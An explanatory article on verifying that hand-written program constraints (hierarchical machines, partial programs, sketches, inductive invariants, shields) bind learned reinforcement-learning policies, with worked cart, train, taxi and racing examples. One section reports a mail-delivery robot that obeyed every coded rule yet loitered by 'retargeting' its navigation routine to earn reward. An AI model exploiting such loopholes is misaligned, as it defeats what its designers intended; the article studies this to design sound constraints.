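# Can hand-written program constraints be verified to bind learned reinforcement-learning policies?

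## What would it mean for a hand-written rule to bind a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play video games, balance robots and steer simulated cars. Training usually produces a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that the training adjusts. Nobody writes down what the network should do in each situation, but designers often know a few things the agent must never do. They would like to write these as rules in ordinary code or logic that hold whatever the training produces. The several ways to attempt this differ a good deal in what anyone can prove about the result.

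### Agents, environments and policies

In a toy example, a cart rolls along a track towards a wall. Its state consists of two whole numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v. At each step the controller picks one of three actions: lower the speed by 1 (but never below 0), keep it, or raise it by 1. The cart then moves forward v cells at its new speed, so from d = 10 and v = 3, braking leads to v = 2 and d = 8. A run ends when the cart stands still at the wall (d = 0) or has gone through it (d below 0). Each step reduces the reward by one point, so a quick arrival is better than a slow one.

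The standard mathematical form for such a problem is the Markov decision process. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r is the reward for each transition. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cart is a simple case because each action has exactly one outcome.

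A policy is a function from what the agent observes to the action it takes. The learner searches for a policy that makes the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … as large as possible. In a neural policy, a trained network takes d and v as inputs and scores each of the three actions. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make actions followed by more reward more likely. A programmatic policy is a short program in a restricted language, such as "brake if d is less than 4v, otherwise speed up", where learning might supply the 4.

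In this scheme, the learner receives states and rewards but no rules. If the trained policy never drives through the wall, that is because avoiding the wall earned more reward during training.

### Why the weights do not show the rules

A user cannot easily tell whether a trained network follows a rule by inspecting its weights. An Atari policy of the kind Kundu (2026) trained in *Same Fix, Different Weights* has 13,586 weights, which are just a list of numbers to its user, and no single number stands for "do not hit the wall". *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) describes neurons, layers and weights as "far-removed from the intent of the actual controller", and gives this as the reason why it is hard to prove claims about a network even when it works well in practice.

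Recent language models can work out some things about a policy from its raw weights, but so far not what its actions do, which a rule about actions depends on. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on Whac-A-Mole. Moles pop up in nine holes, the agent hits one by choosing the "do nothing" action while standing on it, and hitting a bad mole ends the game. They then gave the weights, as text, to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In all three attempts it found the nine holes and named the game. But it wrongly concluded that the agent collects moles by stepping on them and avoids the "do nothing" action.

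The same researchers found an exception. Astra wrote the weights of a network for the game Breakout directly, without training. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero, and two language models translated the network back into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So a network can be legible if someone builds it as a program, but training does not build networks that way. The trained network in the comparison used nearly all of its weights, most of them small.

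Reverse-engineering by hand gets further, but it takes a lot of work. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It shows that 59 of the network's 96 internal channels hold planned moves, and it traces how the network extends and prunes its plans. The study found no clear meaning for 21 channels. Disrupting the memory of the 37 channels outside the planning group still cut the share of solved puzzles by about 10 percent, so those channels also contribute to the network's performance. The study covers only one puzzle game and one modest network, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of such work, concludes that these methods are currently limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. A designer who wants to know whether a rule holds will need a method other than reading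 the network's internals.

### What a rule can be about

Rules about single actions are the simplest to state. For the cart, one such rule is "Never speed up when d is below 10". Checking it in a given state requires only the policy's output there, without considering later states. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call this step-wise verification in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the policy must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a given error of the true one.

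Rules on structure constrain how the policy is written. A designer might require that the cart's policy have the form "brake if d is less than k times v, otherwise speed up", leaving only k to the learner. Anyone can confirm that a policy has this form by reading it. The form does little to limit where the cart ends up, since with k = 0 the cart never brakes.

The rules people care about usually restrict which states the system can reach, such as the rule that d must never fall below 0. This is a closed-loop property, meaning that it depends on how the policy and its environment interact. Checking it requires an environment model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions.

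A sensible rule on actions does not guarantee the rule on states. If the cart starts at d = 9 with v = 3 and the policy holds its speed, the distance goes 6, 3, 0, −3. The cart goes through the wall without ever breaking the rule against speeding up when d is below 10. Marzari and colleagues point out more generally that a policy can be robust at each individual step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound.

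### Binding and departing

A rule *binds* a policy if the deployed system obeys the rule in every state the claim covers, whatever the policy has learned. A policy *departs* from a rule in a state where, without intervention, it would choose an action the rule forbids.

A system can obey a rule that does not bind its policy. A cautious policy may never choose an action that breaks the rule, but another week of training could change its behaviour, and no mechanism would stop it. A rule can bind even a policy that constantly chooses forbidden actions, provided that a mechanism between the policy and the motors blocks them. The hard test is therefore in states where the policy's choice would break the rule. In all other states the policy's choice already agrees with the rule, so obedience there is no evidence of a constraint.

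A claim that a rule binds must specify which states it covers, because no controller can keep a cart from hitting the wall if it starts one cell away at speed 20. A claim that covers very few states may be true but nearly useless.

### Four ways to impose a rule

The designer can build the rule into the form of the policy, so that no setting of the learned parts can violate it. A cart program might let the learner choose among all three actions when d is at least 10, but only between "brake" and "hold" below that. However the learner fills in those choices, the cart will not speed up close to the wall. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar 2018 framework, in which the learner must express its whole policy in a language made for the environment. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) adds that a designer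 can pick the language so that its programs are easier to understand and verify. Those programs still have to be verified, as the k = 0 cart shows.

Placing the rule in the network's starting weights is a much weaker constraint, because training can overwrite them. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write the weights of game-playing networks directly from the games' source code. The best network solved 56 percent of episodes on levels that the language model had not seen. When Lehmann trained the networks further with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), the first update removed most of that success. Random noise of the same size did as much damage. Lehmann measured success at the games, not obedience to a rule, but a rule stored in the same weights would be no better protected.

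A second approach leaves training unchanged and proves afterwards that the finished network obeys the rule. In the step-wise version given by Marzari and colleagues, a network f violates the rule exactly when some input x in a set X produces an output f(x) in a set Y of forbidden outputs. A solver either finds such an x or proves that none exists. The rule binds in a narrower sense than before, because the proof covers only one set of weights and no longer applies if they change.

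The designer can also override the policy at run time with a monitor, often called a shield, that checks each proposed action and replaces or removes any it cannot show to be safe. The policy itself then does not have to follow the rule.

The last option is to give the learner an incentive to comply by subtracting reward for violations during training. Krasowski and colleagues class this as a soft constraint. It is convenient because it needs no environment model, but the learner can still try every action. The resulting policy is usually safer, though without any formal guarantee.

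This can go wrong even with a perfect learner, as the cart example shows. If the cart starts at rest 100 cells from the wall and rewards are not discounted, the quickest way to park is to accelerate to a speed of 10 and then slow down, which takes 20 steps and earns a total reward of −20. If the cart accelerates all the way, it goes through the wall on step 14. With a crash penalty of 5, crashing scores −19 and is the best policy. Raising the penalty to 10 fixes the incentive, because crashing then scores −24. But it does not show that training has found the best policy, or that the network does the right thing in states it rarely encountered. Krasowski and colleagues list poor behaviour in unfamiliar states among the reasons why even a correct reward function leaves safety unproven.

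### Testing and proof

The obvious way to check whether a policy obeys a rule is to run it many times, and such testing is good at finding faults. In a more targeted form of testing called falsification, an algorithm searches for a starting state from which the policy breaks the rule. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification scales to realistic robots better than proof does and needs fewer assumptions, but that failing to find a violation does not guarantee that the policy obeys the rule.

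Test runs without a failure can only put an upper limit on a policy's failure rate. If a policy fails on a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p of roughly 3/N, so 10,000 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. This limit applies only if deployment draws its states the way the tests did, and Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy helps determine which states it meets. If a cart never exceeded speed 5 in testing, the tests provide no evidence about its behavior at speed 9, and a little extra training may lead it to reach that speed.

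Formal verification requires a mathematical argument that covers every state in a specified set, including states never visited. For a cart with d up to 100 and v up to 10, a computer could try all 1,111 states. If distances are real-valued or d has no upper limit, there are infinitely many states, so the argument must cover them all at once.

### Inductive invariants, and one for the cart

The usual tool for this is the inductive invariant. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, define it as a set of states φ that meets three conditions:

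1. φ contains every starting state.
2. φ contains no unsafe state.
3. No step leads out of φ: from any state in φ, every next state that the policy and the environment model allow is again in φ.

The argument is by induction. The system starts inside φ, and if it is inside φ at one step, it is still inside at the next, so it never leaves. Since φ contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one.

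For the cart, the unsafe states are those with d below 0. Let the starting states be those with speed at most 4 and distance at least 6, and let the policy be constant braking. Then φ must leave out any safe state from which the cart will still reach an unsafe one. If φ included every state with d ≥ 0, it would fail the third condition. At d = 1 and v = 3, for example, the cart is still safe, but braking takes it to v = 2 and d = −1.

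A braking cart with speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 cells before it stops, which is v(v − 1)/2. So take φ to be the states where

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The starting states are in φ, because v(v − 1)/2 is at most 6 when v is at most 4. No unsafe state is in φ, because v(v − 1)/2 is never negative for a whole number v ≥ 0. That leaves the third condition. If v is 0, the cart stays where it is. If v is at least 1, braking gives v′ = v − 1 and d′ = d − (v − 1), and therefore

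d′ ≥ v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 = v′(v′ − 1)/2,

so the new state is in φ as well. These few lines cover infinitely many states. From the tightest starting point, v = 4 and d = 6, the distance runs 3, 1, 0, 0 and the cart stops exactly at the wall.

The quantity d − v(v − 1)/2 stays constant while the cart brakes. It is the gap left when the cart stops. Zhu and colleagues use functions of this kind, called barrier certificates, for harder systems. For a pendulum that starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90, they had a solver search for a polynomial that is positive on every unsafe state, is not positive on any starting state, and never increases as the pendulum moves.

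The proof so far covers only constant braking, and it assumes the brakes always work as the environment model describes. It does not yet cover a learned policy, which will sometimes hold or raise the cart's speed. But φ also gives a test for single actions. A step that ends at speed v′ uses v′ cells and must leave v′(v′ − 1)/2 more for braking, so it keeps the cart in φ exactly when the distance before the step, d, is at least v′(v′ + 1)/2. That minimum is 3 for speed 2, 6 for speed 3, and 10 for speed 4. At v = 3 and d = 5, only braking passes. A policy trained to arrive quickly might hold its speed there. The cart would then be at d = 2, still short of the wall, but no sequence of actions could stop it in time.

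## How does a partial program limit what the learner can do?

A partial program is an agent program that leaves some choices to be learned. The designer writes loops, conditions and subroutines as usual, but at certain points lists several options instead of a single instruction. Training determines which option the agent takes in each situation, and a full set of these decisions is called a *completion* of the program. Much of this work comes from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its original purpose was to make learning more efficient, which is the aim given in the description of *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, a code repository for the group's later languages. But the agent can never take an option that the designer leaves out, even if the designer only meant to save training time, so partial programs are a simple example of a constraint that binds the learned policy.

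### Hierarchical abstract machines

In 1997 Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, introduced the hierarchical abstract machine, or HAM. It is a set of finite-state machines that can call one another. Each machine has states of its own, separate from the states of the environment, and these come in four types:

- An action state carries out one action in the environment.
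- A call state runs another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state lists several possible next machine states without fixing which one follows.
- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to its caller.

After an action or a call, a transition function determines the next machine state using features of the environment, such as a sonar reading. The designer writes this function too, so the learner decides only at choice states.

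Parr and Russell tried this on a maze of about 3,600 states, with corridors full of obstacles. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and sideways otherwise. At the top level of their program, the robot chooses one of four directions at each corner or intersection. A second-level machine then drives it along the corridor, and at each obstacle a choice state lists four manoeuvres, two that back away and two that follow the wall. Third-level machines turn these into single moves. Following a wall fails at obstacles that are hollow on the near side, while backing away always works but can waste time. The designer supplies this general knowledge of mazes, and the learner finds out which choice works best at each place in this particular maze.

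A HAM can fix nearly all of the learner's behavior or none of it. Parr's dissertation, *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, describes a "null HAM" that fixes nothing, because its single choice state lists every action at every step.

### Why no completion can break the structure

The cart program that withholds "speed up" when d is below 10 can be written as a HAM with two choice states. The "far" state allows all three actions, and the "near" state allows all but "speed up". After each action, the machine goes to "far" if d is at least 10 and to "near" otherwise.

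Parr and Russell combine a machine H with an environment M into a new decision process, written H∘M, as follows:

1. A state of H∘M is a pair (s, m) of an environment state and a machine state.
2. If m is an action state, there is nothing to decide. The environment responds to the action and the machine follows its transition function.
3. If m is a choice state, the decision is which of the listed machine states comes next. The environment stays as it is.
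4. Actions in the environment earn their usual reward, and choices inside the machine earn nothing.

Call and stop states move control between machines without any decision. Machines may not call each other in a circle, because m alone must determine where control returns when a machine stops. Under that condition, H∘M is itself a Markov decision process. Parr and Russell's central result is that an optimal policy for H∘M gives the best policy for M among those consistent with H. This holds because each policy for H∘M corresponds to one way of running H in M, with the same probabilities and rewards.

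That result concerns reward. The structure holds however well the learner does, because the learner can only pick from the options listed in its current state. In the cart's combined process, no path leads to the pair of "d = 9" and the action state "speed up". Only "far" lists "speed up", and the machine enters "far" only when d is at least 10. The rule therefore holds from the first step of training, even if the learner's estimates are wildly wrong. It would still hold if a neural network made the choices, since the network would only rank the listed options. This relies on the computer running the machine as written and on a correct reading of d.

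### Learning only at the choice points

Parr and Russell show that one can drop all the states between two choices, because the program runs by itself there. This leaves a smaller process whose states are the choice points, the pairs (s, m) in which m is a choice state. One decision in this process may last many time steps.

Their algorithm, HAMQ-learning, works on this smaller process without needing an environment model. It adapts Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q of the total future reward from each option. Suppose the agent picks option c at the choice point (s, m). Until the next choice point it keeps a running reward R, which starts at 0, and a running discount G, which starts at 1. After each environment step with reward r, it updates them in this order:

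R ← R + G·r

G ← γ·G

On reaching the next choice point (t, n), it corrects its old estimate:

Q(s, m, c) ← Q(s, m, c) + α [R + G · max Q(t, n, c′) − Q(s, m, c)]

α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken only over the options c′ that the program lists at (t, n). Suppose γ = 0.999, backing away from an obstacle takes four unrewarded moves, and the best option afterwards is worth 4. The estimate for backing away then shifts towards 0.999⁴ × 4, or about 3.98. In a finite environment, the choices converge to the best ones with probability 1, given the usual conditions on exploration and on how α shrinks.

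In the maze, ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to match the level HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000, and even after 20,000,000 it had not matched HAMQ-learning's best. Parr attributes this partly to blind search, since the ordinary learner wandered around its starting corner while the program kept the HAMQ learner moving down corridors. With a known environment model, the reduced problem took 866 seconds to build and 185 to solve, compared with 4,544 seconds to solve the original. These results come from one maze with a program suited to it, and Parr and Russell acknowledge that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put in.

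The best policy consistent with a program can be much worse than the best policy overall, and Parr warns that poorly chosen constraints lower the quality of the result. To recover some of the lost reward, he proposes letting the agent jump to a different machine state whenever the current environment state has a higher value when paired with it. Parr proves that this never lowers the expected reward and recommends it, but it is a bad idea for a designer who wants the program to bind. A ban on an action in a given environment state still holds after a jump, because the agent still takes only actions that the program allows there. But the agent can now leave a routine halfway, so it may break a rule about order, such as "finish the inspection before leaving the corridor".

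### Interrupts, aborts and memory

Plain HAMs are tedious to write. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) added features from ordinary programming languages to them. The paper's test case is a robot that delivers mail in a building and collects occasional rewards at four places, A, B, C and D. The robot must also recharge its battery, clean its camera lens and avoid the furniture. The environment has 38,400 states.

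Parameters let a single routine for crossing a room serve every direction and speed. Memory variables let the program's behaviour depend on the past, for example on where the last piece of mail has to go. An interrupt suspends the robot's current activity when some condition becomes true, runs a handler and then resumes that activity. An abort does the same without resuming, which is useful when the battery is low.

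Interrupts and aborts matter most for binding the learner. A designer can write "clean the lens whenever it gets dirty" once, at the top of the program, and it applies inside every subroutine, whatever the learner chooses. In a plain HAM, the same check has to follow every state of every machine, and it isn't enforced wherever the designer omits it. The mail robot needed 9 of the new machines, while an equivalent HAM needs 63.

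Andre and Russell prove that the earlier results also hold for the larger language. The combined process is well defined, its solution is the best policy consistent with the program, and HAMQ-learning converges to it. The mail robot's program left 7,816 choice points and 15,800 values to learn, compared with 307,200 values for ordinary Q-learning. The reduction comes from routines that run for many steps without a decision. The cart's two-state machine has a choice point at every step, so with d up to 100 and v up to 10 it only cuts the table from 3,333 values to 3,223.

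### The robot that would not patrol

Andre and Russell wrote the first version of this program assuming that the robot should patrol among A, B, C and D whenever it had no mail to deliver. The patrol machine left the order of the visits to the learner. It called a navigation routine, Nav, with a destination and a speed, and Nav left the route to the learner. Arriving mail interrupted the patrol.

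Delays in delivery carried a large penalty, so the robots could earn the most reward by waiting in the mail room between deliveries instead of patrolling. The trained robots did this even though the program gave them no way to skip the patrol. They started the patrol and called Nav, but inside Nav they chose moves that kept them in the mail room. Andre and Russell call this "retargeting" the routine.

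The robot obeyed every constraint written in the code. It ran the patrol machine when it had no mail, Nav made only moves from its list, and new mail still triggered the interrupt. But the robot violated an assumption the designers had never written down, that calling Nav with destination A means going to A. In the code, A was a parameter that helped determine when the routine ended, and no line required the route to lead to A, let alone by a certain time.

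Andre and Russell then tightened the program to prevent loitering. Nav now took the robot to its destination, but the learned policy earned less reward. The reward had to fall if the change worked, because the tighter program allows only some of the original policies and excludes the best one, which was waiting in the mail room. Whether the second robot is better depends on what the building needs. If the reward measured that need correctly, the mistake was assuming that the robot should patrol, and the first robot's behavior revealed it. If someone did want the four places checked, the reward was wrong and the tighter program compensated for it.

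Based on this, Andre and Russell describe a debugging cycle in which the designer looks at what the agent has learned and adjusts the program. It worked here because the loitering was easy to see. The designer would probably miss a routine that the agent misused once in a million steps.

### ALisp and hierarchical optimality

In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) moved the idea into a full programming language, which later papers call ALisp. It is essentially Lisp with constructs for choices the program leaves open. Andre and Russell also set the standard a learner should meet, *hierarchical optimality*, which means optimality among all policies consistent with the partial program.

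*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) gives a short example. A taxi on a grid repeatedly chooses a waiting passenger, drives to her, picks her up, drives to her destination and drops her off. The program fixes this order but lets the learner choose the next passenger and the route. The driving routine loops until the taxi reaches its target, and on each pass the learner chooses north, south, east or west.

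This loop makes the gap in the mail robot's program easier to see. In every completion, the taxi is at its target whenever the driving routine ends, because the loop has no other exit. But whether the routine ever ends depends on what the learner chooses. Marthi and colleagues assume that it does, considering only completions that finish with probability 1. This assumption is reasonable for the taxi because every step carries a penalty, so driving in circles forever would add up to an unlimited penalty. The mail robot's reward, by contrast, favored never finishing.

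Under recursive optimality, a weaker standard than hierarchical optimality, each subroutine maximizes its own reward without counting what happens after it returns. Marthi and colleagues split the value of an option into the reward while the option runs, the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and the reward after that. A recursively optimal learner leaves out the last part. On a 6-by-6 grid with two passengers, such a learner did slightly worse than a hierarchically optimal one because it took generous passengers to remote places too readily, without accounting for where the taxi would be afterwards. Both kinds of learner still choose from the same lists, so a rule in the program binds them equally.

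Neither kind of optimality makes the taxi safe. In one variant, some squares are cliffs, and driving onto one brings a large negative reward and ends the run. The driving routine still allows all four directions at the edge, including the one that leads off it. The taxi can also move in an unintended direction, so even working near a cliff is risky. Under the best completion, the taxi will choose a generous passenger in the mountains over a stingy one on the plains if the fare is high enough to justify some chance of falling. The designer fixed the order of the taxi's tasks in the program, but discouraged driving off cliffs only through a penalty.

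### Proving an outcome for every completion

The cart with its "far" and "near" lists has the same weakness. Both lists include holding speed, which can still take the cart through the wall. The designer can rule that out by using the invariant φ to build the lists. The program then lists an action only if it passes the test for staying in φ, which is d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2 for the new speed v′. Braking always passes this test for a cart in φ, so the list is never empty. By induction, no completion ever drives through the wall. At v = 3 and d = 7, the learner may still choose between braking and holding. The proof holds whichever it chooses, so retraining cannot invalidate it.

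Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a realistic version with continuous time. A train at position x with speed v must not pass a point e. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the controller may brake at rate B. It may accelerate at rate A only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The terms after x are the distance covered while accelerating for a full cycle and the distance needed to stop afterwards. With v = 20 metres per second, B = 1, A = 0.5 and T = 1, they add up to about 230 metres, while braking immediately takes 200 metres. When the train is between 200 and about 230 metres from e, the controller must brake. The invariant x + v²/(2B) ≤ e means that the train can still stop in time. One can prove in a proof assistant that the invariant holds after any number of cycles, whichever permitted actions the controller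 chooses. Reinforcement learning can then choose among those actions to optimise speed, energy use or comfort. The proof assumes that the brakes deliver a deceleration of B. Much of the paper is about handling uncertainty in such quantities, and it uses the controller as the basis for a shield.

An invariant of this kind stops the train from going too far, but it would not have made the mail robot go anywhere. To get a system to move towards its goal, Sprague and Ögren (2018) use a construction with a timer in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*. A behaviour tree is a hand-written program, common in games and robotics, that keeps rechecking a list of priorities. Theirs has three priorities. If the system gets close to the forbidden region, an emergency controller takes over and brings it well clear. If the learned controller has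 used up its time, a conventional controller takes over and heads for the goal. Otherwise, the tree runs the learned controller, which can be any controller at all.

Sprague and Ögren prove that the whole tree keeps the system out of the forbidden region and brings it to the goal in bounded time, under conditions that mostly concern the hand-written parts. The emergency controller must work from everywhere in a buffer zone around the forbidden region, and that zone must be wider than the greatest distance the other controllers can move the system in one step, so that they cannot jump across it. The conventional controller must reach the goal in finite time from wherever it takes over, without triggering the emergency controller on the way. If Nav had had a timer, and a reliable fixed route had taken over when it ran out, the mail robot would have reached A even if the learner kept choosing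 to wait.

### When outcomes are a matter of chance

Many programs cannot guarantee an outcome. In *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, Batz, Biskup and colleagues (2023) study programs that contain both random steps and choices left open, and look for a strategy for the open choices that provably meets a target, such as a minimum probability of success. The result is correct by construction for programs without loops, but loops need suitable invariants, as in ordinary program verification.

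*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several targets at once, and all its theorems are checked in the proof language Lean. In its example, a robot travels to a goal and at each step moves either two cells, with a 30 percent chance of breaking down, or one cell, with a 5 percent chance. Reaching the goal counts even if the robot breaks down on the last step. For a goal five cells away, the most reliable plan is three slow steps and then a fast one, which succeeds with probability 0.95³, about 86 percent. Going fast throughout saves time but succeeds with probability 0.7², or 49 percent.

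Every way of making the choices achieves at least 49 percent, so 49 percent is the strongest guarantee this program can have if a learner is free to make them. To guarantee 86 percent, the method adds a condition that requires slow steps until the agent is within two cells of the goal and fast steps from then on, which leaves nothing to learn. A program can have a strong guarantee for every completion only if it excludes the poor completions beforehand, and the designer needs a model of the environment to identify them.

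Automating this has limits even without probabilities. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) treats the choices a program leaves open as a game against the environment. The agent picks its own branches, the environment may do anything its description allows, and a successful policy must satisfy a specification in temporal logic (a language for statements using terms such as "eventually" and "always"). No algorithm can determine for every program whether such a policy exists, though checking a given program is decidable for a restricted class.

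Another option is to measure the learned parts and reason about the program around them. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) models the upper level explicitly, with each learned subsystem as one step, and uses the model to verify the probability that the whole task succeeds. If three routines in a row each succeed with probability at least 0.99 from anywhere the previous one may end, the sequence succeeds at least 97 percent of the time. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) similarly trains one policy for each room and exit direction in a building, then computes a plan over them. Its guarantees for the learned policies are "probably approximately correct", meaning that a stated error bound holds with high probability. A Nav routine that loitered would fail such a check, because its measured chance of reaching A would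 be close to zero. Unlike the list of permitted moves, a measurement of a trained routine no longer applies once the routine changes.

The parts of a program left open for learning can also be numbers, as in many program sketches. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (2022) trains such parameters against a safety requirement for the whole program. It uses symbolic execution, which follows sets of possible states through the code instead of single runs. Such an execution is safe if every state in each set meets the requirement at that point in the program. A small change in a parameter can switch the program to another branch, which gives training no gradient to follow, so the method treats branches probabilistically and estimates a safety loss. This loss is an estimate that training tries to reduce, so a low value does not by itself prove that the finished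 program is safe.

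## What do program sketches guarantee about the policies found within them?

A partial program lists options, and the learned policy picks among them while the program runs. A sketch leaves parts of the program text unwritten, such as numbers, conditions or whole expressions, and a search fills them in before deployment. The result is a short, complete program that people can read and that is much easier to analyse than a neural network. Whether it obeys a rule depends on which programs the sketch permits and how the search chooses among them.

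### Sketching in program synthesis

Sketching comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. The programmer writes a partial program that sets out the strategy, and an automated procedure works out the low-level details (Solar-Lezama, *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*). *JSketch*, a version for Java by Jeon, Qiu and colleagues, uses *holes* for unknown constants and *generators* for expressions that the procedure must pick from a set. The programmer also writes assertions, statements that must hold whenever the finished program runs.

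*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) fills the holes in a sketch by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One component proposes values that work on all current test cases. Another looks for a case in which the resulting program violates an assertion, and adds it to the test cases.

For the cart, a sketch could be "brake if d is less than k times v, otherwise hold the speed", where the hole k is a whole number. The assertion is that d never falls below 0 from any start with a speed of at most 4 and a distance of at least 6. Suppose the first proposal is k = 0. The checker finds the start d = 9, v = 3, from which the cart never brakes and goes through the wall. The smallest k that prevents this is 2. The checker then finds d = 8, v = 4, where the cart holds its speed once, reaches d = 4 and brakes too late. With k = 3 there are no counterexamples, because a cart that holds its speed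 at d ≥ 3v still has at least 2v cells left, which for speeds up to 4 covers the v(v − 1)/2 cells it needs for braking.

The guarantee comes from the assertion, since the sketch alone permits k = 0. It covers only what the assertion states. From d = 9 and v = 3, the cart with k = 3 stops two cells short of the wall and stays there, because no assertion requires it to arrive. Such tools often check runs only up to a fixed length, which limits the guarantee further.

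### A reward in place of the assertion

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) brought sketches into reinforcement learning and replaced the assertion with a reward. The task is to find the program with the highest expected reward in a given environment among those the sketch permits. If the cart's reward has no crash penalty, the best value of k is 0, because a cart that never brakes is at least as fast as one that does.

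Programs in their framework take the history of observations and actions so far and return the next action. Apart from constants and basic operators such as addition, the language has two main constructs. *Peek* reads one entry of the history, such as the latest sensor reading, and *fold* combines a fixed number of recent entries, for example by adding them up. A sketch is a grammar that restricts this language.

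Their main example is a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The sketch for it uses PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering for steering some quantity towards a target. "PID" stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that the controller adds up. If h is a sensor's reading and ε is the target, the sketch defines them as follows:

- P = ε − h, the present error.
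- I = the sum of ε − h over the last five readings, which grows when an error persists.
- D = the previous reading minus the latest one, which counteracts rapid change.

The controller's output is c₁P + c₂I + c₃D, and the search finds the three coefficients. A program in the sketch is either one such controller or has the form "if B then E₁ else E₂", where E₁ and E₂ are programs of the same kind. The condition B compares a weighted sum of current sensor readings with zero, or joins several such comparisons with "and" and "or". The designer therefore knows in advance that the car will switch between PID controllers, but not how many, when it will switch or how strongly each will react.

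On the Aalborg track, the search found an acceleration program that reads only two of the 29 sensors. The target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The coefficients are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 in both cases. If the car is on the centre line and its engine has been running steadily at 0.40, the output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.16, so the car speeds up gently.

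A "policy sketch" can be confused with a program sketch. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas et al., 2016) uses the term for a list of subtask names attached to a task, such as "get wood, use workbench" for making planks. Each name has its own neural policy, which the agent reuses in every task that lists the name. The method reached higher rewards faster than the alternatives it was compared with. But the names don't rule out any actions, so the "get wood" policy doesn't have to get wood, much as the mail robot didn't have to go to A under Andre and Russell's first program.

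### Searching with a network as a guide

Searching for a good program by reward alone is hard, because a small edit can turn a fast lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues therefore use a trained network as a guide, in an algorithm called Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS):

1. Train a neural policy with ordinary deep reinforcement learning.
2. Let it drive one lap, and record what it observed and how it acted.
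3. Generate programs from the sketch, tune them to imitate the recorded actions, run them, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
4. Drive a lap with the current program. For each situation it meets, look up what the network would have done there, and add both to the record.
5. Generate programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first. Tune their numbers to minimise the total difference between their actions and the network's over the whole record, and keep the closest match.
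6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reward stops improving.

Step 4 matters because no program imitates the network perfectly. A slightly wrong steering program may drift towards a wall, where the network never went on its own lap, so the original record has no example of how to recover. When the researchers left this step out, the search within its 12-hour limit found no program that could finish a race on either training track.

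The network influences the numbers in the program and the choice among structures, but it cannot add a structure that the sketch excludes. A rule such as "the output is always that of some PID controller" therefore holds for the resulting program, however strangely the network behaves. This rule is weak, though, because it permits almost any driving.

### What the races showed

The programs were slower than the network they imitated. On the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the network averaged 54.3 seconds per lap and the program 61.6. On Aalborg the times were 1:50 and 2:39, so the program took about 45 percent longer. Without the sketch, searching the full policy language produced no program that finished a race on either track. The "if" constructs mattered much less than the sketch. Programs limited to a single PID controller per action took 61.6 seconds on CG-Speedway-1 and 2:45 on Aalborg.

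The programs also steered far more smoothly than the network. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering actions was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. On Aalborg, it was 0.25 and 0.90. The researchers also tested both with the engine-speed and track-position sensors, the two the program depended on most, randomly blocked half the time. On CG-Speedway-1, the network crashed after 21 metres, while the program drove almost two kilometres before crashing.

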